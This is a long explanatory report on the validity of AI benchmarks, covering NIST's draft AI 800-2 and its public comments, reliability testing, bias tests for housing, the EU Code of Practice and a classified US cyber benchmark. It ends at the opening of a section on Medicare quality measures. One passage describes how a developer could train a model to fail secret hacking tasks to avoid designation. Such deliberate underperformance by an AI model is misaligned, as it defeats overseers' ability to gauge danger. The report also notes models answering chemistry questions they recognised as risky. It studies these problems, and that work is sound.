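NIST, the US standards institute, publishes drafts about AI evaluation for public comment. In January 2026 its centre for evaluating AI models, then named CAISI, released *NIST AI 800-2*, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models. The guide contains no test questions, so commenters could improve its advice to evaluators but could not correct an answer key. Better advice makes a score more valid only if evaluators follow it and choose or run their tests better as a result. NIST's adoption of a comment, even word for word, would therefore not be evidence that any score had become more valid.

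### What NIST recommends

The guide is voluntary. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organisations that build AI systems, use them or test them for others. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), one of the replies NIST received, goes through the draft practice by practice. The practices follow the order of the work:

1. Define the objective of the evaluation (practice 1.1) and select benchmarks that meet it (practice 1.2).
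2. Design the protocol, which sets the rules for prompts, tools, attempts and scoring, then run the test, track the results and fix bugs (practices 2.1 to 2.4).
3. Analyse the results statistically, share the details, and qualify any claims (practices 3.1 to 3.3).

The first two practices matter most for validity. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), NIST wants evaluators to write down how they will use the results and which construct they are trying to measure. They should then document what each candidate benchmark measures, and whether it measures that construct directly or by proxy.

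Suppose an online shop wants to know whether an AI agent can handle refunds without staff. Under practice 1.1, the shop would write that it will use the result to decide whether the agent may issue refunds alone, and that the construct it wants to measure is how correctly the agent applies the shop's refund rules in a conversation. Under practice 1.2, it would note that a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations comes close to this construct, while a general reasoning test is at best a proxy. The shop might still pick the reasoning test because it is cheap, but it would have a record of the mismatch.

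NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less suited to subjective tasks or those where a person works alongside the model. The draft treats the decision whether to allow internet access during a test as especially important, since a model may look up the answers. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals or standard errors, which Bean and colleagues found in few benchmark papers.

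Some of this advice would have done little about the errors found in well-known benchmarks. A confidence interval doesn't account for wrong answer keys, so an evaluator could have followed the statistical advice and still reported misleading FrontierMath scores before the 2026 correction. The practice on debugging is more relevant, because an engineer who reads a model's failed attempts may notice a correct answer that the program marked wrong, provided the engineer can see the key.

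### Who commented, and about what

NIST invited comments on any part of the draft and asked specific questions, including which practices were missing, which content was wrong, and when benchmarks are less useful than other kinds of evaluation. Comments were due by email by 31 March 2026. NIST said that it did not plan to publish them, but that they might be subject to public disclosure. Outsiders therefore don't know how many people commented or what most of them wanted.

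Some commenters, including the Princeton researchers, posted their own letters. Eighteen civil rights and civil society groups signed the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). The Box Commons, a small group, posted its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), which is mostly about what else the guide should cover.

The table sorts their main requests. A request concerns validity if it would change how well a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it, scope if it would extend the guide to other readers or kinds of evaluation, and interests if it would protect a particular group or decide who gets public money.

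| Request | From | Bears mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Run each task several times and report how much the results vary | Princeton researchers | Validity |
| Warn evaluators that faulty answer keys distort measures of a model's confidence | Princeton researchers | Validity |
| Record whether a benchmark can detect discrimination in the sector where people will use the system | Fair housing coalition | Validity and interests |
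| Spend NIST resources on public benchmarks for housing, lending and similar fields | Fair housing coalition | Interests |
| Monitor systems after deployment | Fair housing coalition | Scope |
| Treat behavioural safety as a separate area of evaluation | The Box Commons | Scope |
| Cover evaluations that people use for certification | The Box Commons | Scope |

A comment that serves someone's interest can still be correct about validity. The coalition wants to protect people from discrimination, and it also identifies something existing benchmarks do not measure.

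### Reliability beside accuracy

The Princeton researchers use "reliability" as engineers do, to mean a property of the AI system rather than of the test. They point out that NIST's framework for managing AI risk treats "valid and reliable" as the base of trustworthiness and defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. They argue that benchmark results almost always report accuracy rather than reliability.

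An invented example shows what accuracy leaves out. Two agents each have an accuracy of 70 percent on 100 tasks. Agent A always succeeds at the same 70 tasks and fails the other 30, while Agent B has a 70 percent chance of success on each attempt at any task. The table gives the expected results of running each task five times, as the Princeton team did.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 70% | 70% |
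| Tasks passed in all five runs | 70 | 17 |
| Tasks with mixed results | 0 | 83 |
| Tasks failed in all five runs | 30 | Fewer than 1 |

Agent B passes a given task five times in a row with probability 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A company could keep Agent A away from the 30 tasks it fails, but no set of tasks is safe to give Agent B. Although Agent B is unreliable, the benchmark measures its average accuracy fairly well, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points over the 500 attempts.

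The researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, and divided reliability into four parts:

- Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and software faults.
- Predictability is whether its confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often it breaks set rules and how much harm results.

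Agents often handled real faults well, such as a service that failed to respond, but struggled when someone phrased the same request differently. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while a combined measure of consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks.

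The researchers asked NIST to list reliability as an evaluation objective in practice 1.1, next to capability. Under practice 1.2, evaluators would check whether a benchmark supports repeated runs, systematic variations of each task, questions about the agent's confidence, and explicit rules the agent must not break. The draft mentions the number of attempts per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

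Cost is the main argument against this. One run of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's standard harness cost about $26,000, so five would cost about $130,000, and repeating all five under one set of altered conditions would double that. A university group would struggle to pay for it. NIST could reasonably make repeated runs a firm recommendation for agents that will act without supervision and leave them optional for a quick comparison of chatbots. The researchers make a similar distinction when they write that an agent with 90 percent accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to replace one.

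Their comment also reports that some answer keys were wrong on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, predictability scores improved for almost every agent. To see why, suppose an agent says it is 90 percent confident on each of 100 tasks and completes 90 of them correctly, so its confidence is accurate. If the key is wrong on ten tasks and the agent was correct on nine of those, its recorded score falls to 81 percent and it seems overconfident by 9 points. If a rival loses the same 9 points, the ranking by accuracy stays the same, but both agents look worse at judging their own work. The team that corrected Humanity's Last Exam found a similar effect on the questions it changed.

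The researchers have a stake in the outcome because they are asking NIST to adopt a framework they developed. They support it partly by noting that aviation, nuclear power, car-making and industrial control independently arrived at similar categories. That is suggestive, but an aircraft part works under specified conditions, whereas users can type anything into a chatbot. A direct test would check whether reliability scores predict an agent's failures in actual use better than accuracy does. It would provide stronger evidence than the field reports the researchers mention.

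### Benchmarks for housing and lending

Before commenting on NIST's draft, the National Fair Housing Alliance used it to examine whether several language models showed racial bias when they recommended homes to buyers. One concern was steering, or directing people of different races to different neighbourhoods. The alliance concluded that the most consequential decisions come in the first stage, when evaluators choose what to measure. An evaluator who chooses wrongly can carry out the other two stages perfectly and still miss the harm.

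The coalition wants practice 1.1 to include testing high-stakes systems for two kinds of discrimination. The first is disparate treatment, in which a system gives different answers to people whose requests are identical except for race or another protected characteristic. An evaluator can test for it by sending the same request for a three-bedroom house twice, changing only the buyer's stated race, and comparing the neighbourhoods the model suggests.

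The second is disparate impact, in which outcomes differ between groups even if nobody mentions race. A model might favour applicants from certain postcodes, for instance. Changing the stated race in an otherwise identical request would not reveal this. The evaluator would need to compare results by group, using realistic applications from many people.

General bias benchmarks are a poor substitute for either test. A model could answer every question on BBQ correctly and still steer house buyers. A BBQ score may support a claim about stereotypes in short reading questions, but it would not justify using the model at a bank or housing authority. Validity depends on how people use a score, so the coalition's request to document whether a benchmark can detect discrimination is largely a request for better validity evidence. That documentation would matter little to someone comparing coding assistants,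 which is a good reason to limit the request to high-stakes uses. The coalition sets that limit for the tests it wants in practice 1.1, but not for this request.

The letter also reports two problems with the housing evaluation that would be useful for other evaluators to know about. The alliance used a language model as the judge and realised that the evaluation could break if the model's owner retired it. People who checked the raw data by hand also found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that the automated scoring had missed. The letter doesn't give figures for how many models the alliance tested or how often the models steered buyers, so NIST could learn from it that steering is a problem but not how large a problem.

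In one of its arguments, the coalition seems to confuse contamination with gaps in coverage. It refers to the draft's advice on contamination, but warns that models may do well on existing benchmarks because these don't test the full range of discriminatory patterns. Keeping test items private wouldn't fix that. Evaluators would have to write items about practices such as steering or redlining, which is denying loans to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there.

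Other requests go beyond what a guide to benchmarks can do. The coalition asks NIST to require monitoring after deployment, advise organisations what to do when an evaluation finds harm, and put resources into benchmarks for seven priority fields. These may be good policies, but NIST cannot require anything of companies in a voluntary guide. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation that signed the letter, says the letter's two priorities are the civil rights requirements and the new benchmarks. The new benchmarks would probably do more for validity, because evaluators can't select a housing benchmark until someone makes one.

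### What companies ask for

AI companies may also have commented on the benchmarking guide, but NIST did not plan to publish the emailed comments, so outsiders depend on the companies to post them. For its consultation on the security of AI agents, however, NIST put the submissions on a public docket. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises them. The most common position, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and the trade association ITI, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents rather than create a new regime.

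Companies that already follow the existing frameworks would save money if NIST built on them, so they have an interest in asking it to. But CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asked for the same thing, which suggests that there are also good reasons for it. The docket shows who made each request, so anyone can take this into account.

In 2025, Hugging Face, a company that hosts more than two million AI models for download, commented on another NIST project, a proposed standard on AI testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Hugging Face (2025) argued that AI evaluation is broader than those four activities and includes exploratory testing and studies of real-world impact. The Box Commons made similar points about scope the following year.

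### Tracing a comment to a change

NIST does not appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2, so there are no changes to compare with the comments yet. In July 2026, almost four months after comments closed, an international guide that builds on AI 800-2 still linked to the January draft.

If the final version lists reliability in practice 1.1, the Princeton researchers can plausibly claim some influence. But NIST could also have taken the idea from an unpublished comment, or from the research paper the team had already released. NIST could settle such questions by publishing the comments with a short response to each, much as US agencies respond to the main objections when they issue binding regulations.

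NIST had earlier published two drafts of *NIST AI 800-1*, which advises developers on how to manage the risk that people will misuse their models, for example to make weapons. The first draft came out on 26 July 2024 and the second in January 2025. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), people could comment on the second draft until 15 March, by email or through a public docket. The second draft gave more detailed advice on evaluating models and added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks. This meets the first grade of evidence, because NIST changed the guidance after a consultation. It doesn't show which commenters were responsible, or whether any developer's tests improved.

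NIST has followed different rules for each of these consultations:

| Subject | Comments closed or close | What NIST said about publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI models (AI 800-1, second draft) | 15 March 2025 | Public docket available |
| Automated benchmarks (AI 800-2) | 31 March 2026 | No plan to publish |
| Framework for custom AI tests (AI 200-2) | 6 October 2026 | May release comments |

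The guide on benchmarks has the least open comment process of the three, although it recommends that evaluators share details and data so that others can check their work. NIST doesn't intend to publish the comments it receives by email, which may make a company more willing to describe a failed evaluation. It may also make a company that wants an easier test more comfortable asking for one.

Researchers could still measure the guide's effect without seeing any comments. They could repeat the review by Bean and colleagues in a few years and check whether more than 16 percent of papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A rise would suggest that practice had improved, but the guide might not be the cause. These methods also don't show whether a benchmark measures the right thing. In a better study, one group of evaluators would get the January draft and another the final version,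 and both would choose benchmarks for the same job. If the second group's choices better predicted how the models later performed in that job, the revision would have improved validity.

### A guide written by government institutes

*Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, adapts the NIST draft for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. The network consists of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union.

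NIST advises evaluators choosing a benchmark to read the test items where they can, and to check that the items are neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between models. They should also consider how many items there are, how varied they are, and whether models may have seen them in training. If the benchmark measures only something related to the objective, evaluators should gather evidence that the two are connected. If a program or language model does the grading, they should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

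The network also warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators toward what a machine can score easily. For example, reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam had to reject questions that asked for a proof or an explanation.

The guide also applies to the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses. It distinguishes how a model produces its answers from how the evaluator scores them, and recommends scoring every model the same way. Prompts and settings should also stay the same if the evaluator wants to compare models under equal conditions, but they may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance. By that advice, both of GPT-6 Astra's scores are legitimate, but they measure different things.

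The public seems to have had less of a part in this guide than in NIST's. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), members of the network met industry and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025. They published an initial list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a second meeting, in Seoul in July, with industry leaders and civil society organisations. The network completed the guide around the same time.

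NIST mentions no public comment period in its account of the February list, and it is unclear whether the network held one before completing the July guide. People at the meetings could give their views directly. Others could comment on the NIST draft and hope the network would adopt any resulting changes, but the network used the draft from before the consultation.

Governments had their own interests in the result. NIST wrote that the February consensus reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts, and that CAISI would use the network to advocate for US interests as well as for sound measurement. This doesn't make the advice wrong, and most of it is standard measurement practice, but interests can enter a technical guide through governments as well as through consultation with companies and civil society.

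Ideas can also reach the guide's writers without a formal comment. The guide's advice to define the construct, state what the definition leaves out and measure the parts separately closely matches the checklist from Bean and colleagues. The network also refers readers to the Princeton team's paper on reliability, but only for more detail on evaluating AI agents, a topic the guide mostly leaves out. The fair housing coalition's concerns are further from the guide's subject, because the guide excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would include tests for racial steering. Its example about hiring software concerns the choice between missing fewer strong candidates and filtering out more unqualified ones.

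### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, goes further than advice. It gives model developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign commit to the measures in the chapters they accept. Independent experts wrote the code over about ten months. Nearly 1,000 participants, including developers, academics and civil society groups, could comment on three drafts.

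The chapter on safety and security covers the most capable models. The international network notes that Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test, such as the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified. It has external validity if the result also holds outside the test, and it is reproducible if others can repeat it and get the same result.

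The code also requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test such a model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the signatory searches early and finds nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often, since few organisations can test a leading model for dangerous capabilities. A developer could avoid outside testing by searching half-heartedly. But without the exception, a shortage of evaluators could delay a model for reasons unrelated to its safety.

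The consultation included developers, who would bear the cost of outside evaluation, and civil society groups, many of which want more of it. The final wording is a compromise that either side might have proposed, so readers cannot tell from the text alone whose comments prevailed. To trace a change to its source, someone would have to compare successive drafts with the comments submitted between them.

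The requirement could still affect validity more than NIST's guide does, because the European Commission can ask a signatory for evidence that it has kept its commitments. The best evidence of an effect would come from comparing the tests that signatories ran before and after July 2025. Researchers could count the faulty items in each set and check whether outside evaluators got the same results. Even then, a fall in errors would combine any effect of the consultation that shaped the code with the effects of a binding commitment and of better models for finding faults.

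### Newer drafts on custom tests and uplift

NIST released two more drafts on evaluation in the second half of 2026. The first, *NIST AI 200-2*, is for organisations that want to design assessments around their own goals. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes a four-stage method in which an organisation puts an AI system through a series of "events", like an athlete in a decathlon. Each event produces data on something the organisation wants to measure. The online shop from the earlier example might combine a benchmark of refund conversations with a trial involving real customers.

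This framework is about the real-world effects of AI systems, so it covers some of what the fair housing coalition wanted from NIST. NIST didn't connect the framework with the coalition's letter in its announcement, and work on it may have started long before the letter. NIST asked commenters which kinds of testing the framework fails to address and which parts it should clarify or remove. It also told them that staff might use AI to summarise their comments. If NIST releases the comments, people can check whether the summary kept the technical objections.

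The second draft is about *uplift*, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened *NIST SP 2400-801* for comment on 24 November 2026. "SI" stands for super intelligence, a term now in the name of NIST's renamed centre, CAISSI. Comments close on 22 February 2027, after 90 days, compared with 60 for the benchmarking guide.

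A study of uplift usually compares people who have an AI system with people who don't:

uplift = success rate with AI − success rate without AI

The uplift a study finds depends heavily on its comparison group. Novices who can search the internet will do better than novices with no help, so a study that lets its comparison group search will usually find less uplift from the same model. The number of participants also matters. If 40 of 100 people succeed with AI and 30 of 100 succeed without it, the estimated uplift is 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the study could not rule out that the AI made no difference. Scientists who run trials with human participants know these problems well and could usefully comment on how a guide should deal with them.

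Before releasing this draft, CAISI had worked on a benchmark about uplift, Scale AI's chemistry test DualChem. A Scale researcher told FedScoop that one aim was to study how much uplift a novice can get from a language model. However, Scale's reported results cover about 30 models answering questions. The models were generally about 50 percent accurate, and the best reached about 67 percent. A model's accuracy is at best a proxy for uplift, because a novice may be unable to use a correct answer or might have found it without AI.

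Scale describes DualChem as a new tool for the government. Experts curated its questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The public can't read the questions, so people can't report errors in the answer key, though they have until February to comment on how to measure uplift in general.

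## The classified US cyber benchmark: selection without public comment

While NIST was taking comments on its drafts, other parts of the US government were building a classified benchmark to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. President Trump ordered it in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a critical article from the think tank Center for American Progress, traces the order to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

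### Who builds the test and who sets the threshold

Section 3 of the order, published as Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires a classified process for assessing models' "advanced cyber capabilities". It also requires a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The order gives no public definition of either term. It divides the work as follows:

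| Task | Who does it | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain the benchmarking process | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA | The National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and NIST |
| Determine the threshold | The director of the NSA | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others in the Department of War |
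| Design a voluntary framework for access to models | The same three agencies, with AI developers | The same as for the benchmarking process |

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August. The order lists NIST for the benchmarking process but not for the threshold, and it does not mention CAISI, a centre within NIST.

It is less clear who applies the threshold to a particular model. The sentence about the NSA director immediately follows the wording on setting the threshold, and a later clause lets developers ask "the Federal Government" whether their model qualifies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the text as having the director both set and apply the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, also expects the director to make the final decision on each model. That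 is the most natural reading, but the text is somewhat ambiguous.

Developers have a formal role only in the framework, which lets them ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. The passage on the benchmark says only that the agencies will share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The agencies could ask developers for advice on the tests, but they don't have to. The order doesn't provide for public comment on either the benchmark or the framework.

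The order also rules out mandatory licensing, so a developer can in principle ignore the process, though doing so might be risky. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to remove Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from public access, and two weeks later OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. These events suggest that a high score could lead to serious restrictions on a developer's models, but they came before the benchmark was due, so they are not evidence about its quality.

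### What is known since August

In early August an official said the framework was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*), but said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic (Semafor, *View*). These accounts concern the framework, and it is unclear whether the benchmark was also ready on time.

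The government has reviewed at least one model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and found the process "productive". Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the result of a review, or even acknowledge that one took place.

Some details have leaked. Axios reported that open-source models are exempt, according to Blaze Media's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). Politico's sources said the reviews would cover only the most capable American models. If both reports are right, an open model could have the same hacking abilities as a covered one and never take the test. But in mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unresolved.

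The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the complete framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August (Protect Democracy's *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026)), then sued two White House offices, the Treasury and part of the Commerce Department (Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026)). It also wants the names of participants and the rules for access, according to TechRadar. Around the end of October, the National Cyber Director's office declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The NSA is not a defendant. If the lawsuit succeeds, it will probably reveal the rules around the benchmark but none of its tasks.

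The latest public milestones are deadlines for internal controls and external auditors, which the White House announced on 3 December when it met companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord. The summary in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) does not mention the benchmark.

### CAISI stops publishing its assessments

Before the order, CAISI tested leading models and published some of its findings, but it stopped publishing in June. The Wall Street Journal reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to halt publication while the government carried out the order. The article, which Hindustan Times reproduces as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, relies on unnamed sources. These sources said that CAISI was still testing models internally, and that some officials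 thought the order had given a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

CAISI's published assessments let outsiders compare developers' claims with a second measurement. A large disagreement would have been a reason to look for a fault in one of the tests. The UK's AI Security Institute now fills more of this role. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. That comparison covers only what the companies chose to publish, so CAISI may have found weaknesses too.

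The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, Stanciuc reported in July (*Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

The assessments did not return after the centre was renamed CAISSI in autumn. On 8 November, Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told Burke that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carry the story. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please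 the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

The centre has stopped publishing its assessments of particular models, so the public cannot read how the leading ones did in its tests. It still issues guidance, including the November draft on measuring uplift. In October, it joined CISA and a centre at the NSA in publishing ten practices for handling incidents with AI agents, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

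### Reasons for secrecy

One good reason to hide the tasks in a cyber benchmark is contamination, which was also a reason to keep FrontierMath private. Contamination usually raises scores, but here a developer might prefer a low score so that its model avoids designation. A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them while keeping the same skills elsewhere.

Hickok, who is critical of the order, grants a second reason for keeping the tasks secret. Adversaries who could read them could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. This risk is separate from the usual worry about contamination, because it would remain even if every AI company behaved perfectly. Semafor's columnist adds that the reviews may be useful mainly for telling the government early what new models can do in attack and defence, which is information it would want to keep private anyway.

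A security agency may also be able to make a more valid test than outsiders can. The NSA presumably knows a good deal about how real intrusions work. It could check whether models that score well on the benchmark also perform well against realistic copies of systems the government defends. Few public benchmarks are checked against any outside measure like this, although there is no public evidence that the NSA uses one either.

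These reasons apply to the tasks and detailed results, but they are much weaker for the rest of the process. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She proposes publishing the kinds of capability that trigger a designation, the standard of evidence, and yearly counts of reviews and their outcomes.

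Companies can aim to stay just below a public threshold. De Mooy discusses one common threshold, the amount of computing used in training, which several laws and bills set at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can check that number, so it is very reliable, but it is a poor measure of hacking ability. Better algorithms reduce the computing a given skill requires, and further training can add dangerous skills without crossing the threshold. De Mooy would therefore use a public number only to decide which models need a closer look, and keep classified tests for that closer look.

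### How an error could change a designation

The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch errors in it. An agency that both sets and applies a standard has few chances to discover that the standard is wrong.

In an invented example, the benchmark has 100 tasks and the NSA decides that a model which completes 60 is dangerous enough to cover. On 15 of the tasks, the automatic check rejects correct solutions. OpenAI found this kind of fault in the same share of SWE-bench Verified items. A model that can solve 66 of the tasks, spread evenly across those with sound and faulty checks, would get credit for 0.85 × 66, or about 56, and would not be designated because of the faulty checks.

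Whether the faulty checks affect which models are covered depends on how officials chose the threshold of 60. Suppose the NSA had set it by running a model it already considered dangerous, which could actually do 60 percent of the tasks. The faulty checks would have lowered that model's score to 51, so the threshold would be 51 and the new model would be covered after all. Faults that affect all models equally mostly cancel out when the threshold comes from the same test. They do not cancel out if officials choose the number in advance, or if they later replace some of the tasks and keep the old threshold.

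If the 100 tasks are a sample of many similar ones, a score of 60 has a margin of error of almost 10 points either way, so two equally capable models could land on opposite sides of the line by chance. The harness could also determine the result, as it did for ARC-AGI-3. The agencies have not disclosed whether they test models with the developer's safeguards on or off.

Developers are the outsiders most likely to notice a fault, since they may receive an assessment of their own model. OpenAI's objection to the ARC-AGI-3 harness shows how useful such a complaint can be. But a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to dispute a designation, not a pass. Developers would tend to report checks that accept failed attempts, because those raise the score, and keep quiet about checks that reject successful ones, which are the worse fault in a test of danger. De Mooy's proposal for a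 written explanation and a right of appeal would therefore mostly correct errors that make models look too dangerous.

Public comment would not fix these faults either, but people could comment on unclassified rules, such as how often the agencies must rerun a test near the threshold, or when a change to a model requires a new test. Hickok notes that drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permits all combine published criteria, public comment and records that others can later review to some degree.

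### Checking by federal research centres

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Defense Department designate some federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors, which would allow independent review without publishing anything secret. These centres are private or university-run institutions that work mainly for one government sponsor. They include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, parts of MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

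The proposal borrows from FedRAMP, the programme for approving cloud services for government use, in which an outside assessor examines a service and a federal agency then decides whether to authorise it. Under the proposal, a research centre would act as the assessor between the developer and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from AI companies. They already have secure buildings and suitable staff. Adding an assessor would take time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts with the department.

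What this would validate depends on what the centres do. If they only rerun the NSA's benchmark, they can find out whether the score is reproducible, but a second team that uses the same faulty checks will get the same wrong score. FedRAMP has less of this problem because its security requirements are public, so people outside the process can argue that a requirement is mistaken.

The centres could do much more if the NSA let them examine the benchmark itself. Their engineers could attempt a random sample of tasks without seeing the intended solutions, a check that would have caught many of the faults in SWE-bench and FrontierMath. They could also read the models' failed attempts, try other harnesses, and compare the range of tasks with what they know about real intrusions. The NSA could test the centres' thoroughness by planting some faulty tasks and counting how many they report. The government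 could probably publish the overall error rate without revealing any task.

Even a careful review of that kind could not establish how much hacking ability is too much, because that is a judgement about risk, and engineers have no special authority over it. The public also could not check the assessors. They would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government, since the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors much of their work. A centre that had helped to build the benchmark could not count as a third-party reviewer. The Federation treats the centres' existing relationships with the security agencies as an advantage. Those relationships do help with access to secrets, but they are a drawback if the assessor must be willing to embarrass its sponsor.

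### Two government tests with more in public view

Scale AI's chemistry benchmark DualChem and NIST's Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation programme also keep their test items hidden, but the public knows more about how they work.

| | Classified cyber benchmark | DualChem | NIST's evaluation programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the subject | The president | The government, at Scale's request | NIST, for the first phase |
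| Who supplies the items | Government agencies | Experts, for Scale | Researchers and other contributors |
| Who can enter a model | Developers, through the voluntary framework | Scale picked about 30 models | Any developer that accepts the terms |
| What the public can see | That the process exists | Size, subject, type of reviewer and overall scores | Subjects, rules and results |

DualChem came from a research agreement that Scale and the government announced in February 2025. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company asked which areas of national security to start with, and that the government chose chemistry. The benchmark contains realistic questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, whereas older tests had focused on openly harmful requests. Scale therefore measured both whether a model's answer was right and whether the model recognised the risk in the question.

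The models' assessments of how serious the risk was often differed from the experts', and the models usually answered even when they had identified the risk. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. This could be a weakness in the models' safeguards. Its size is hard to judge without a figure for how often the experts agreed with each other, because a model cannot match all the experts when they disagree.

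The accuracy scores have a similar problem. Experts reviewed DualChem's questions, but people had also checked Scale's SWE-bench Pro, and it still contained faulty items. If a tenth of DualChem's answer key were wrong, and the best model never matched a wrong answer, the model's score of 67 percent would mean it was right on about 74 percent of the sound questions. Scale sells testing services and hopes DualChem will be a blueprint for tests in other fields, so it has a good commercial reason to publish an error rate from an outside audit.

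NIST's programme is more open because outsiders can supply the tests. According to PYMNTS, its first phase covers models that work with both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. Developers can also submit a model and see how it compares with competitors' models under the same rules. NIST plans four phases and is accepting only a few outside models and tasks in the first.

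A genomics laboratory that gives NIST a dataset gets a comparison of leading models for its own kind of work. That comparison is useless if the dataset's answers are wrong, so the laboratory has a better incentive to get them right than contributors to Humanity's Last Exam, who could win prizes for questions that models failed. The answers still need checking, and only the contributor or NIST can find errors, because developers and the public can't read the items.

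NIST warns that scores from the first few datasets should not be taken to predict performance in all real uses, and that publishing a result is not an endorsement. NIST could reduce the risk of hidden errors by releasing each dataset once it is no longer in use. Outsiders could then count the errors and roughly estimate how many to expect in the datasets still in use. The NSA could also release a few old tasks, once the weaknesses they involve are fixed everywhere and no longer reveal anything about what the government can detect.

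## Health-care quality measures and school tests: what review achieved outside AI

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, adjusts doctors' payments partly according to quality measures, such as the share of a doctor's patients whose blood pressure is under control. Anyone can comment on new measures before Medicare adopts them. Some measures have also passed a formal review called endorsement. In 2018, a committee of doctors rated endorsed and unendorsed measures by the same method. Nobody has made such a comparison for AI benchmarks.

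### From a draft measure to a doctor's pay

Most of these measures are fractions. For one blood pressure measure, the denominator is the number of patients aged 18 to 85 with diagnosed hypertension, and the numerator is how many of them have blood pressure below 140/90. A doctor with 200 such patients, 150 of them below the limit, scores 75 percent.

The agency that runs Medicare is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS's *Get a Clue About Measure Reviews* (2024), the transcript of an information session, describes most of the route from draft to use:

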